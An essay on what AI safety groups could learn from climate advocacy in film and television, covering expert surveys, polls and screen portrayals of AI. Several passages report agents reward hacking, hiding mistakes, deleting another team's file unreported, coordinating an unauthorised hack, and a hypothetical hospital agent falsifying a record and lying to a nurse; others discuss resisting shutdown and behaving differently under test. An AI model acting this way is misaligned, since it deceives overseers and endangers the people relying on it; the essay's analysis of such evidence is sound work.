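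Adding the second message, that 88% of experts agree climate change is a crisis, made no difference. This matters for AI because the claims that AI safety groups want to make are much closer to "it is a crisis" than to "humans are causing it."

The messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them or had been more mistaken about the consensus, including people on the political right and those who trusted climate scientists less. Many viewers have heard less about expert opinion on AI than about the 97% agreement among climate scientists, so hearing about it might move them more. But the experiment tested a clear message that nearly all scientists agree. A truthful message about AI would be something like "half of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more", which some viewers would find terrifying and others reassuring. In the Engagious dial tests, a vivid incident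 seemed to affect viewers more than warnings from company heads.

An AI safety group is therefore only slightly less persuasive for lacking a figure like the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet. It is somewhat less useful as an adviser to film and television writers, because its consultants have to explain how experts disagree.

### What an adviser could truthfully tell a screenwriter

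A consultant could say without hedging that many people who build the most advanced AI fear it might kill everyone, and that some have said so publicly under their own names. She could add that in 2023 the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at about one in twenty, as long as she gave the year and explained that the figure was a rough guess. In 2024, 3% of researchers named extinction as their *biggest* worry, which she could explain to a writer who had read that only 3% worry about it.

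She would have to object if a newsreader in the script announced that "scientists agree AI will destroy us", because the line is false. The newsreader could instead report that a senior researcher has resigned and that former colleagues back the researcher's warning, as happened in September 2026.

Percentages in dialogue need the same care. Suppose two engineers at an AI company are arguing about the risk of catastrophe, and one says "ten per cent" while the other says "seventy". The writer should know whether each means extinction or loss of control, by what year, and whether each assumes that anyone will try to stop it. The audience needn't hear all of this, but the scene will be better if the engineers discover that they agree on how dangerous the AI is and disagree only about what the government will do.

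Advice to screenwriters about sceptics of AI catastrophe would be the reverse of Good Energy's advice about climate sceptics. A climate drama misleads viewers if it gives equal weight to a scientist who denies that humans are warming the planet, because almost no such scientists exist. But more than four in ten experts in Field's survey thought the risks of AI were overstated, so an AI drama would mislead viewers if every competent researcher in it expected a catastrophe. The script can include a character who understands the technology, isn't being paid to play down the risks, and believes that people will always be able to turn it off. An adviser can't tell the writer that experts have proved this character wrong.

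## What a writer can show on screen today

An adviser who accurately reports expert opinion gives a screenwriter material for dialogue. Climate groups can also suggest scenes that show the problem itself, such as a smoky sky, a flooded street, or a hospital corridor full of people who collapsed in the heat. AI catastrophe has not happened, so a writer has to invent it. But AI systems now do things their makers did not intend, and a script can show a character discovering an example. It is harder to say what a viewer can fairly conclude from that scene than from one showing a heatwave.

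### Mobile phones and solar panels

In TheWrap's *Why Screenwriters Should Keep Climate Change Top of Mind in Their Scripts*, Joyner argues that stories that leave out climate change are starting to look odd, just as a script set today would if nobody in it had a phone. Talking to August, she described a range of ways to include it. The smallest is set dressing, such as solar panels on a roof, an electric stove or an electric car. Nobody in the scene mentions them, and August thinks the studio may not notice. The next is a passing remark or joke, such as a sitcom character dressing up as Greta Thunberg for Halloween. The largest is a series such as *Years and Years*, in which the changing climate affects a family throughout the story.

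Good Energy makes one argument about realism, which the phone comparison supports, and another that viewers copy what they see. A gas stove is realistic, but Good Energy asks for an electric one because it wants electric stoves to seem normal and desirable. Joyner says this works because it worked with smoking. Quinn Emmett, a screenwriter who joined her on the podcast, pointed out that warning labels, lawsuits and restaurant bans also helped reduce smoking. He also cited research in which the biggest influence on whether people buy solar panels was whether a neighbour had them. That finding would support Good Energy's second argument if viewers treat television characters as neighbours, but he offered no evidence that they do.

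AI fits easily into a story set today. Characters might ask a chatbot for a recipe or legal advice, and a script in which nobody ever does may soon look dated. But a chatbot on screen shows the technology without showing any danger, much as a car in a climate story shows a source of emissions but not the flooding they contribute to.

The closest AI equivalent to a solar panel in the background of a scene would be a safeguard that no character comments on. A pharmacist might have to countersign whatever the hospital's AI orders, or a bank's system might wait for a person to approve a large payment. These details cost almost nothing to film. If viewers copy what they see, such scenes could make human oversight seem normal, though they wouldn't explain why anyone needs it.

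### How scientists connect a heatwave to climate change

A hot day on its own proves little about climate change, because heatwaves occurred before people warmed the planet. A writer can truthfully link a heatwave scene to climate change because of attribution, which is evidence that a particular process caused an event or made it more likely.

Scientists first define the event, for example as the three hottest days over a certain region. They estimate the probability of heat at least that extreme in today's climate, then the probability in a climate without human-caused warming, and divide the first number by the second. If the heat now has a 1-in-20 chance each year and would otherwise have had a 1-in-100 chance, warming has made it five times as likely. They can also estimate how much cooler an equally rare heatwave would have been without that warming.

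Scientists have no second Earth to compare with, so they use climate models and old weather records. For example, *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave*, from the French climate laboratory LSCE, compares days with similar atmospheric circulation in 1950–1987 and 1988–2025. Circulation is about the same in both groups, so a difference in temperature mostly reflects the warmer climate.

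In June 2026 a heatwave broke records across western Europe. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) estimates that a similar June heatwave would have been about 3.5°C cooler during the day in 1976. Even in 2003, such daytime heat would have been about 10 times less likely, and the night-time heat more than 100 times less likely. These comparisons suit a screenwriter because a character can be old enough to remember 1976 and 2003.

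*Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (Barnes, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) estimates that heat killed 2,183 people in England and Wales from 18 to 28 June. It estimates that 825 (38%) of them, with a range of 441 to 1,230, would not have died at the lower temperatures of a world without human-caused warming. The May heatwave killed fewer people, 553, but climate change accounted for 59% of those deaths. June's share was lower because the heat was so extreme that it would have killed many people even without climate change.

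The size of the effect is uncertain. Barnes and colleagues estimate that peak temperatures would have been 3–4°C lower without warming, but climate models attribute only 1.4–1.8°C to it, a figure the researchers consider conservative. Attribution studies don't always find that climate change contributed, which gives a consultant more reason to trust the method. World Weather Attribution studied 22 events from 2025 in depth and found that climate change had made 17 of them more likely or more severe, according to Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025*.

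### What could play that part for AI

AI researchers can expose some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to a suspected cause of bad behaviour, leave others alone, and compare the two groups. Climate scientists cannot do the same with the planet's climate, because they have no second Earth to use for comparison.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Some agents saw that a teammate had cheated and had its work accepted. When they moved on to a new problem, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Exposure therefore made cheating about 2.2 times as likely. Climate scientists use the same kind of ratio to describe how much more likely warming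 made a heatwave. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, because most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected".

That is good evidence about why agents cheat, but it doesn't connect cheating to catastrophe. Climate scientists can use the same physics to study last June's heatwave and the heatwaves of 2080, but AI researchers have no tested model of how a cheating agent could lead to a permanent loss of human control. Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A consultant therefore has to judge each kind of present-day incident separately as evidence about the danger.

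### Cyberattacks and call centres

In autumn 2026 people used AI agents to carry out a wave of cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said these were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

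Scribner describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use extremely powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. The cyberattacks are a small, early example of the first route. In a drama about a gang that shuts down a city's hospitals, a writer could truthfully suggest that more capable AI would let such a gang do more damage. The drama wouldn't show whether an AI system might develop aims of its own, because the AI in these attacks did what its users wanted.

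Call centres are weaker evidence. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that worldwide employment in them has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The fall coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that doesn't show how much of it they caused. Measuring their effect would require an estimate of how many call centre jobs there would be without them. In the Philippines, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, The Straits Times reported.

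Even if AI caused the whole decline, people losing jobs to AI is different from humans losing control of it. The two could become connected if companies came to depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer switch it off. A writer could build a good story on that, but a 5.3% fall in one occupation doesn't show that it is happening.

### Agents that cheat

An AI agent that cheats on a task is closer to what people fear from misalignment, because it does something its user did not want. This cheating, called reward hacking, is a much smaller version of what goes wrong when a system rewarded for completing jobs ends up pursuing computing power.

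The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive, but it warns that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or try harder to conceal it.

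How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one of the incidents. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

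Agents also misbehave outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported online, and its classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection is more useful for finding plots than for estimating how often agents misbehave.

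*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is smaller and more careful. It describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and hid something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR adds that these agents appear to be far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down. The list dates from early 2026 and relies mostly on what companies disclosed, so METR can't rule out much worse incidents.

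The title of Cawley's (2026) *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* states a common inference. It has some merit, because a company that can't stop an agent from faking a test result has little reason to trust it with a power grid. However, an agent would also need other abilities to cause a catastrophe. Scribner lists long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, and cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control.

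Low cheating rates are also hard to interpret. They may mean that a company has trained its model better, or that the model cheats less when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because measuring a heatwave doesn't change its temperature.

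Anthropic's report assesses the risk that misalignment in its own models could lead to catastrophe. It raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

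Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of the conclusions.

A writer could misuse the review to understate or overstate the risk. A character who says "independent experts checked, and it's safe" leaves out the reason, which is that the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous, and that may change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. It would also be false for a character to say METR found that AI was about to escape.

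### One hospital, two scenes

Suppose a British hospital drama has an episode about each subject. The climate episode is set in June 2026. The wards are too hot to sleep in, patients on trolleys fill the corridors, and managers turn away everyone whose life isn't in danger. An elderly man who lived alone in a top-floor flat dies of heatstroke. His daughter asks a doctor whether climate change killed him.

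The doctor can't truthfully say yes. Barnes and colleagues estimated that 38% of the heat deaths in England and Wales that month would not have happened without climate change, but they can't identify which ones. A good answer would be "We'd have lost some people in any heatwave, but not this many," which is accurate and is something a tired doctor might say.

In the AI episode, the hospital uses an AI agent to book scans and judges it by how few patients miss their deadline. The agent loses an urgent referral. To keep its record clean, it marks the patient as having cancelled, and when a nurse asks whether anyone has missed a scan, it answers no. Three weeks later the patient arrives in the emergency department, much sicker. The nurse checks the system's log, finds the false entry and has the agent switched off.

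In a script based on METR's evidence, the agent can plausibly hide the mistake from a busy nurse, but it should leave the log intact. If it erases the log, copies itself to another hospital and fights the shutdown, the script shows a forecast rather than documented behaviour. A writer may want to do that, but the consultant should point out where the forecast begins.

| What a viewer might conclude | Heatwave scene | AI scheduling scene |
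|---|---|---|
| Things like this already happen | Yes. East Surrey Hospital restricted itself to life-threatening emergencies in June 2026 | Partly. Agents have cheated and concealed it, but this hospital case is invented |
| Scientists know what made it likelier | Yes, and they can estimate by how much | Partly. Experiments can show what makes agents cheat more often |
| It will get worse if nobody acts | Yes, because further warming makes extreme heat more common | Nobody knows. Agents may cheat less often but do more damage when they do |
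| It could end in human extinction | The scene gives no evidence of this | The scene gives no evidence of this |

The heatwave scene supports more of these conclusions than the AI scene does, but neither supports the last one. A viewer of the AI episode could reasonably blame the target rather than the AI, because a human clerk under the same pressure might have falsified the same record. That reading needn't ruin the episode, since misalignment often begins with people measuring the wrong thing. To show why an AI system might be worse than a dishonest clerk, the writer could have the nurse learn that 40 other hospitals use the same agent.

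A longer story could draw on the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents had also taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. These incidents are stronger material than a lost referral because the agents acted outside their limits on real networks, but they don't show that an agent could keep control if people tried to take it back.

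### What a character can do about it

A climate story can show a solution working, with a character who installs a heat pump, takes the train, or helps an elderly neighbour through a hot week. Good Energy's playbook includes a story outline called "Maria's Two Worlds", which follows one girl over 50 years in two versions of her life. Society acts late but drastically on climate change in one version, while in the other it carries on much as before and the world rapidly collapses. Viewers can see what the action achieved because Maria is the same person in both.

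AI offers few such choices. Someone who stops using a chatbot doesn't make the next model noticeably safer, since a few companies decide how to build it. A writer adapting Maria's story to AI would also struggle to show what went right. Viewers recognize a solar panel and know that it produces electricity without burning coal, but nobody has a proven method for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. METR thought the risk was low because the models were not capable enough, but that reason doesn't help a writer who needs the good world to stay good as AI improves.

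The difference is smaller than it looks, because climate campaigners don't put most of their hope in personal choices either. Emmett told August that the biggest levers are elections, legislation and the candidates who will vote for it. Joyner complained that the fossil fuel industry popularised the idea of a carbon footprint to make individuals feel responsible for a problem that companies and governments caused. A character in an AI story can also vote, organise colleagues, leak a document or refuse to approve an unsafe system.

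Emmett suggests asking what each particular character can do. That question works well for AI if the writer chooses characters with some power over it. An evaluator can refuse to sign off a test, and a hospital manager can insist that a nurse sees every cancelled scan. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to work out what its agents had done, which is close to the plot of a detective drama. Most viewers will never have such a job, but they could still come away wanting somebody to do it, which is more useful than feeling guilty about using a chatbot.

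### Films take years and AI changes in months

Emmett gave August an example of what can happen during production. *Station Eleven*, a series about a deadly pandemic, began filming before Covid-19. When Emmett watched it afterwards, the medical scenes looked bizarre to him because the staff weren't wearing masks.

Climate stories are less exposed to this. A heatwave scene from 2023 would still make sense in 2026, even if its temperatures seemed a little low. An AI script can go out of date before it is cast. In July 2026, Constantin reported that all five models in the UK test had cheated. By early December, Gray Swan was reporting a cheating rate below 1% for a new model. The tests were different, so the two results don't prove that cheating declined. But a film released in 2029 with the line "they all cheat" might look as odd as those unmasked doctors. It might also look complacent, if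 agents had by then become better at hiding what they did.

Setting the story further in the future doesn't solve the problem, because the writer then has to guess how capable AI will be. A writer is safer leaving out model names and exact claims about what models can do, and building the plot on something likely to last, such as a company that trusts a score because checking the work would cost too much. News broadcasts and text on computer screens can wait until the edit, when a consultant can check them again. A television series can adjust more easily than a film, because its writers may still be working on later episodes when the facts change.

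## Whether fiction about AI is missing or mistaken

Good Energy could open its campaign by pointing out that scripts hardly ever mentioned climate change. AI safety groups can't say the same about AI, because intelligent machines have appeared in films since *Metropolis* in 1927. If they have a complaint, it is about portrayal, meaning what a story shows AI to be, do and cause.

### What AI looks like on screen

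The most detailed count, *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), records what 108 robots look like and do in a selection of 134 science-fiction titles, mostly films but also television series such as *Humans*. It defines a robot as any artificial being that senses and acts by means of technology, which includes HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but excludes Pinocchio, who is brought to life by magic.

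Of the 108 robots, 74 had a roughly human shape, and 68 of those could deal with people about as well as a person could. Just under half of all the robots were servants or soldiers, and another 15% began as servants but left their duties during the story. Of the 59 robots that served or assisted someone, 49 stayed loyal, which is more than one would expect if *The Terminator* were typical.

Saffari and colleagues chose titles mainly for their popularity and required only a score above five out of ten on the film site IMDb, so the sample reflects popularity more than quality. Because every title had to contain a robot, the study can't show how common robots are in films generally. The four researchers tagged the robots themselves and don't report checking whether independent coders would have agreed. Nearly all the titles were in English, and the researchers regret leaving out Japanese animation.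 About a third dated from the five years before the study, perhaps because studios were making more robot films by then or because people still talked about recent ones.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is broader but less exact, and summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts, including film scholars, AI researchers and journalists. They thought English-language stories tended to give AI a human body and to show it either ending disease and drudgery or enslaving and destroying everyone. This was expert judgement, but one speaker had analysed the subtitles of over 100,000 films and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. On this evidence, films already deal with loss of control, the subject AI safety groups most want stories to be about.

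The workshops also produced an explanation for why AI on screen so often has a body. Film and television need something to show, and viewers easily identify with a robot played by an actor. Stories need conflict, so a perfect world makes for a dull script. Studios also prefer films that resemble earlier hits. These reasons apply even to a writer who knows that a dangerous AI would probably be software in a data centre. That writer still has to put somebody on the screen, and a consultant who only supplies facts doesn't help with that.

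*Fiction meets fact*, a more recent review of films and streaming series, also finds AI characters with human-like emotions and intentions, but it only discusses examples. A search found no newer count and no estimate of the share of all films or episodes that involve AI. The nearest thing to a measure of familiarity is a 2016 CBS News survey. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 19% of its respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

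### What audiences already believe

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely predictions about AI were to ever come true. Destroying humanity was rated likely by 53% and very likely by 20%, while 63% expected AI to become too advanced for humans to control. If these answers are taken at face value, the American public is far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher in Grace's survey.

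These answers shouldn't be taken at face value. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would *never* surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely to become too intellectually advanced to control, so at least 24% must have expected both. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't call that a mostly negative effect. Part of the explanation is that people could answer "not sure" about AI's overall effect but apparently not about the individual predictions. The poll is good evidence that the idea of destruction by AI is familiar and doesn't strike most people as ridiculous, but it gives little reason to think they have considered how it would happen.

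Three more polls followed the warnings of September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In the AP-NORC poll of October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders, who reported the result, described the risk of AI escaping control as "once the stuff of science fiction".

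These polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend. It is easier to be concerned that AI could threaten human survival than to think it will probably destroy humanity. In summer 2025, more than a year before the warnings, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) had already found 69% concerned about AI "dominating humans". The 73% in September 2026 therefore needn't mean the warnings changed many minds. Wording can also lower reported concern. When YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

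People can worry about AI without knowing much about it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to avoid being shut down. There is reason for some caution about this result, because the institute campaigns on these dangers and decided which answers were correct. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar lack of knowledge among 5,154 adults surveyed in summer 2026, who got an average of 48% of 12 statements about AI right. An audience like this needs another warning less than it needs a story that shows how the danger works.

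### Whether films put these ideas in people's heads

It is unclear from surveys whether people who expect AI to destroy humanity got the idea from films. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't separate films from the other two. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the main sources were social media, news and science communicators. People may, however, forget where they picked up an idea.

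The timing is evidence against old films as the main cause of public fear of AI. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so any fear it caused should have been present by 2018. Yet in a 2018 Gallup survey, also cited by Kelley and colleagues, 76% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. By September 2026, Quinnipiac found 53% expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives. The two questions differ, but the old films were the same in both years, while AI and the news about it had changed greatly. Fear has also risen over shorter periods. In repeated YouGov polls about AI ending the human race, concern rose within months of March 2025.

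People's fears don't match the films very well either. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing it, even though the poll followed weeks of news about rogue agents. If films about robot uprisings had shaped these fears, more people should have chosen the agents.

Films may still shape what people imagine once the news has frightened them, as they seem to have done in the Engagious dial tests. If so, fiction has little effect on how much people worry but a considerable effect on what they picture, which a poll that asks only "how concerned are you?" cannot detect. *Scary Robots*, a survey of the UK public, comes a little closer by measuring responses to descriptions of eight common hopes and fears about AI. Most of them aroused more concern than excitement, according to Kelley and colleagues. The survey shows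 how people react to a story when they hear it, but not whether stories gave them their beliefs.

An experiment could test this. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch a film about a robot uprising, a film about a misbehaving software agent, or a comedy with no AI in it. A few days later, they would ask everyone to describe in their own words how AI might harm a lot of people, and count how many answers involved robots. A method for sorting such answers already exists. In 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and sorted what they said they felt about AI into 92 categories, including "AI takes over".

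Comparing countries is a weaker test. In Britain the usual image of an intelligent machine is the Terminator, according to the Royal Society, whereas in Japan it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. If the Japanese turned out to be calmer about AI, Doraemon might be part of the reason, but Britain and Japan differ in so many other ways that nobody could say how much he contributed. Comparing fans of robot films with everyone else is also difficult, because people who like robots go to see films about them. Saffari and colleagues mention a 2011 study that looked for a link between watching such films and having a *positive* attitude to robots.

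### Four corrections and who disputes them

AI safety researchers tend to object to the same features of AI on screen: its human body, the moment it becomes conscious, its hatred of people, and the single switch that turns it off. Experts outside the field accept some of these objections more readily than others.

Hardly anyone disputes that an AI could be dangerous without a body. Software with access to money can pay people to do physical work. The experts at the Royal Society's workshops also wanted fewer humanoid robots in portrayals of AI, partly because they thought that showing robots replacing workers one for one distorts the debate about jobs.

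Saffari and colleagues observe that robots in films start wanting to survive once they become self-aware or can make decisions for themselves. Safety researchers don't think the danger depends on awareness. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke at one of the Royal Society's workshops, is known for the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it feels nothing. Many sceptics agree that machines won't become self-aware, but conclude that there is therefore nothing to fear. They dispute whether advanced AI would pursue its goals so persistently, a question that split the experts in Field's survey.

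Safety researchers would replace the fictional AI's hatred with indifference, like that of a company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse and has nothing against the frogs. A consultant can safely suggest this correction, since few experts would defend the hateful machine as a forecast, but experts disagree mainly about whether an indifferent AI would ever be in a position to do such harm. The consultant shouldn't take the correction too far, because chatbots learn from human writing, including many stories about evil robots, and one that *talks* as if it hated people is quite realistic. It would be a mistake, though, to treat that talk as an explanation of what the chatbot does.

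Experts disagree most about whether people could switch off an AI. Safety researchers say that a very capable system would copy itself elsewhere, make itself too useful to turn off, or behave well until nobody could turn it off. Judging by METR's incident list, the experts in Field's survey who disagreed are probably right about the agents of early 2026. The off switch should therefore work in a story set today, but nobody knows whether it would work in 2035, so a consultant has to ask when the story is set before correcting a shutdown scene.

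Some researchers want to correct AI stories in the opposite direction. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) complain that science-fiction imagery of robots threatening mankind, together with people's habit of seeing human qualities in machines, encourages inflated claims that AI is close to general intelligence. They would advise a screenwriter to make the machine less like a mind, while an AI safety group would advise making it less like a person but keeping it dangerous. Both would get rid of the metal skeleton. Altmeyer and colleagues' own experiments address a narrower point. They could read rough map coordinates out of an untrained neural network, so finding such patterns inside a model doesn't prove that it understands geography. The experiments don't address the possibility that a system without human understanding could still do great damage.

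Corrections can also go out of date. In 2021 Saffari and colleagues listed fluent conversation among the things film robots could do and real ones couldn't. Four years later, 58% of the people in the Yahoo/YouGov poll had used a chatbot. In 2018 the Royal Society's experts thought human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. A guide for screenwriters that had stated this as fact would now contradict the companies building the technology.

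### Old films, new films and *Writing Doom*

Some old films do better on these four points than their reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet, the military AI behind the killer robots, starts its war when its operators panic and try to shut it down. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has no human body and shows no hatred, and it turns on the astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it. The central AI in *I, Robot* takes over a city because it has decided that people need protection from themselves, a fair picture of what can happen when a system takes an instruction too far. Audiences seem to remember the machines' red eyes better than why they attacked, so part of what safety researchers want to correct is how people remember the films.

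*Writing Doom*, the short film in which television writers plan a season about a superintelligent villain, gets all four points right because it is almost entirely talk. The superintelligence exists only in the writers' discussion, so it never needs a face or a voice, and the newcomer with the doctorate can steer colleagues away from giving it a villain's motives. The writers also find, as a real writers' room would, that heroes can't plausibly outwit something far cleverer than they are. But nobody else in the room knows enough about machine learning to contradict the newcomer, so viewers don't learn that other experts would. And few series could fill ten episodes with people arguing round a table.

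*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) shows how much of an AI catastrophe a studio will depict without help from AI safety groups. Its villain, the Entity, is software loose on the world's computer networks. It spreads lies, wins human followers and works its way into the nuclear arsenals. It also wants a secure bunker where it can keep running after a nuclear war, so the writers evidently considered its need for electricity. Powerful people would rather control the Entity than destroy it, which is a believable reason for a disaster to get worse.

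The film is weaker on the Entity's motive and on how it is stopped. Officials in the previous instalment describe the Entity as self-aware, but the story never gives a satisfying reason why it should want everyone dead. In the end the heroes trap it in a single storage device with a fraction of a second to spare. A consultant couldn't have talked the studio out of that ending and shouldn't have tried. But the film could have fixed the motive with one line from an analyst, explaining that the Entity's makers trained it to survive every attempt to remove it from enemy computers, and that it now treats all humans as if they were trying to remove it.

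*Companion*, also from 2025, fails nearly every item on the list, but these failures hardly matter. Iris is a robot girlfriend who looks human, discovers what she is, shuts down on a spoken command and finally kills her owner. The trouble starts because he has removed the limits on her behaviour so that she will kill a man whose money he wants. This is misuse of AI by a person, which Quinnipiac found to be the more common fear. The film is also more about controlling boyfriends than about robots. Saffari and colleagues note that screenwriters have long used mistreated robots as metaphors for racism and class divisions. An adviser could have correctly told the writer of *Companion* that real AI has no body, but that would not have helped with the film.

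### Why a mention count would mislead

Joyner thinks almost any mention of climate change is better than silence. Counting mentions makes sense only on that assumption, which doesn't hold for AI. Suppose researchers searched 1,000 scripts from each of two years for words such as "AI", "robot" and "chatbot", then read the scripts that contained them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
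|---|---|---|
| Scripts with a word from the list | 100 | 200 |
| AI is only in the background, such as a robot vacuum cleaner | 60 | 150 |
| A machine wakes up and turns on people | 30 | 45 |
| An AI pursues an aim its makers didn't intend, and the story explains why | 10 | 5 |

The mention count doubles, from 10% to 20%, while the number of stories that AI safety groups want falls by half. Among scripts in which AI is dangerous, the share that explain the danger drops from 25% (10 of 40) to 10% (5 of 50). A group that had published the first year's mention count as proof of neglect would have to call the second year's a success.

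To measure portrayal, people have to watch the films, as the coders did for the Climate Reality Check. They could answer questions like these about each one:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Would the plot work without the AI? | Yes (stop here); no |
| What form does the AI take? | Software; a robot shaped like a person; another machine |
| Why does it do harm? | A person uses it to; it pursues an aim its makers didn't intend; it hates people; no reason given; it does no harm |
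| Does the story show where its aim came from? | Yes; no; it has none |
| Who had a chance to prevent the harm? | The company; a government; one hero; nobody |
| What happens when someone tries to stop it? | One action works; it takes many people; they fail; nobody tries |

The Climate Reality Check gives each film a pass or a fail. An AI version shouldn't, because experts disagree about some of the questions it would cover. Reviewers can instead record what happens in each film, such as a single switch stopping the machine, without judging whether it is realistic.

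Two people should code each film independently, because "it hates people" is a matter of interpretation. The percentage of films on which they agree overstates their reliability, since coders will often agree by chance when most films get the same answer. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one coder finds hatred in 30 of 100 films, a second finds it in 25, and they agree on 85 films. By chance they would both say yes 7.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.25) and both say no 52.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.75), for an expected agreement of 60%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is decent, but the coders probably need a clearer definition of hatred.

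The sample would have to be large. If AI mattered to the plot in 30 of 250 popular films, and 9 of those 30 explained where the AI's aim came from, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A study that started from a list of AI films would measure portrayal more precisely, but like Saffari and colleagues' study, it couldn't show how common such films were. A research team with enough money should do both studies.

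### Climate writers had a portrayal to correct too

Supporters of copying the climate programme can fairly reply that climate groups faced bad portrayal as well as too little coverage, because writers equated climate change with the apocalypse. A writer who hears "climate change" and pictures New York under ice will see no place for it in a sitcom, and may well not want to write about the end of the world. Good Energy's playbook and consultants dealt with this by suggesting other stories. AI safety groups could do the same, whether or not they count mentions.

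Changing fiction about AI would be harder than changing fiction about climate, though. Climate groups were mostly filling a gap, since viewers could name only a couple of disaster films. AI groups would be competing with decades of popular robot characters that studios know how to sell. Their best hope may be that studios copy past hits. The Royal Society's report points out that this habit can speed up change once an unusual film succeeds and gives studios a new model.

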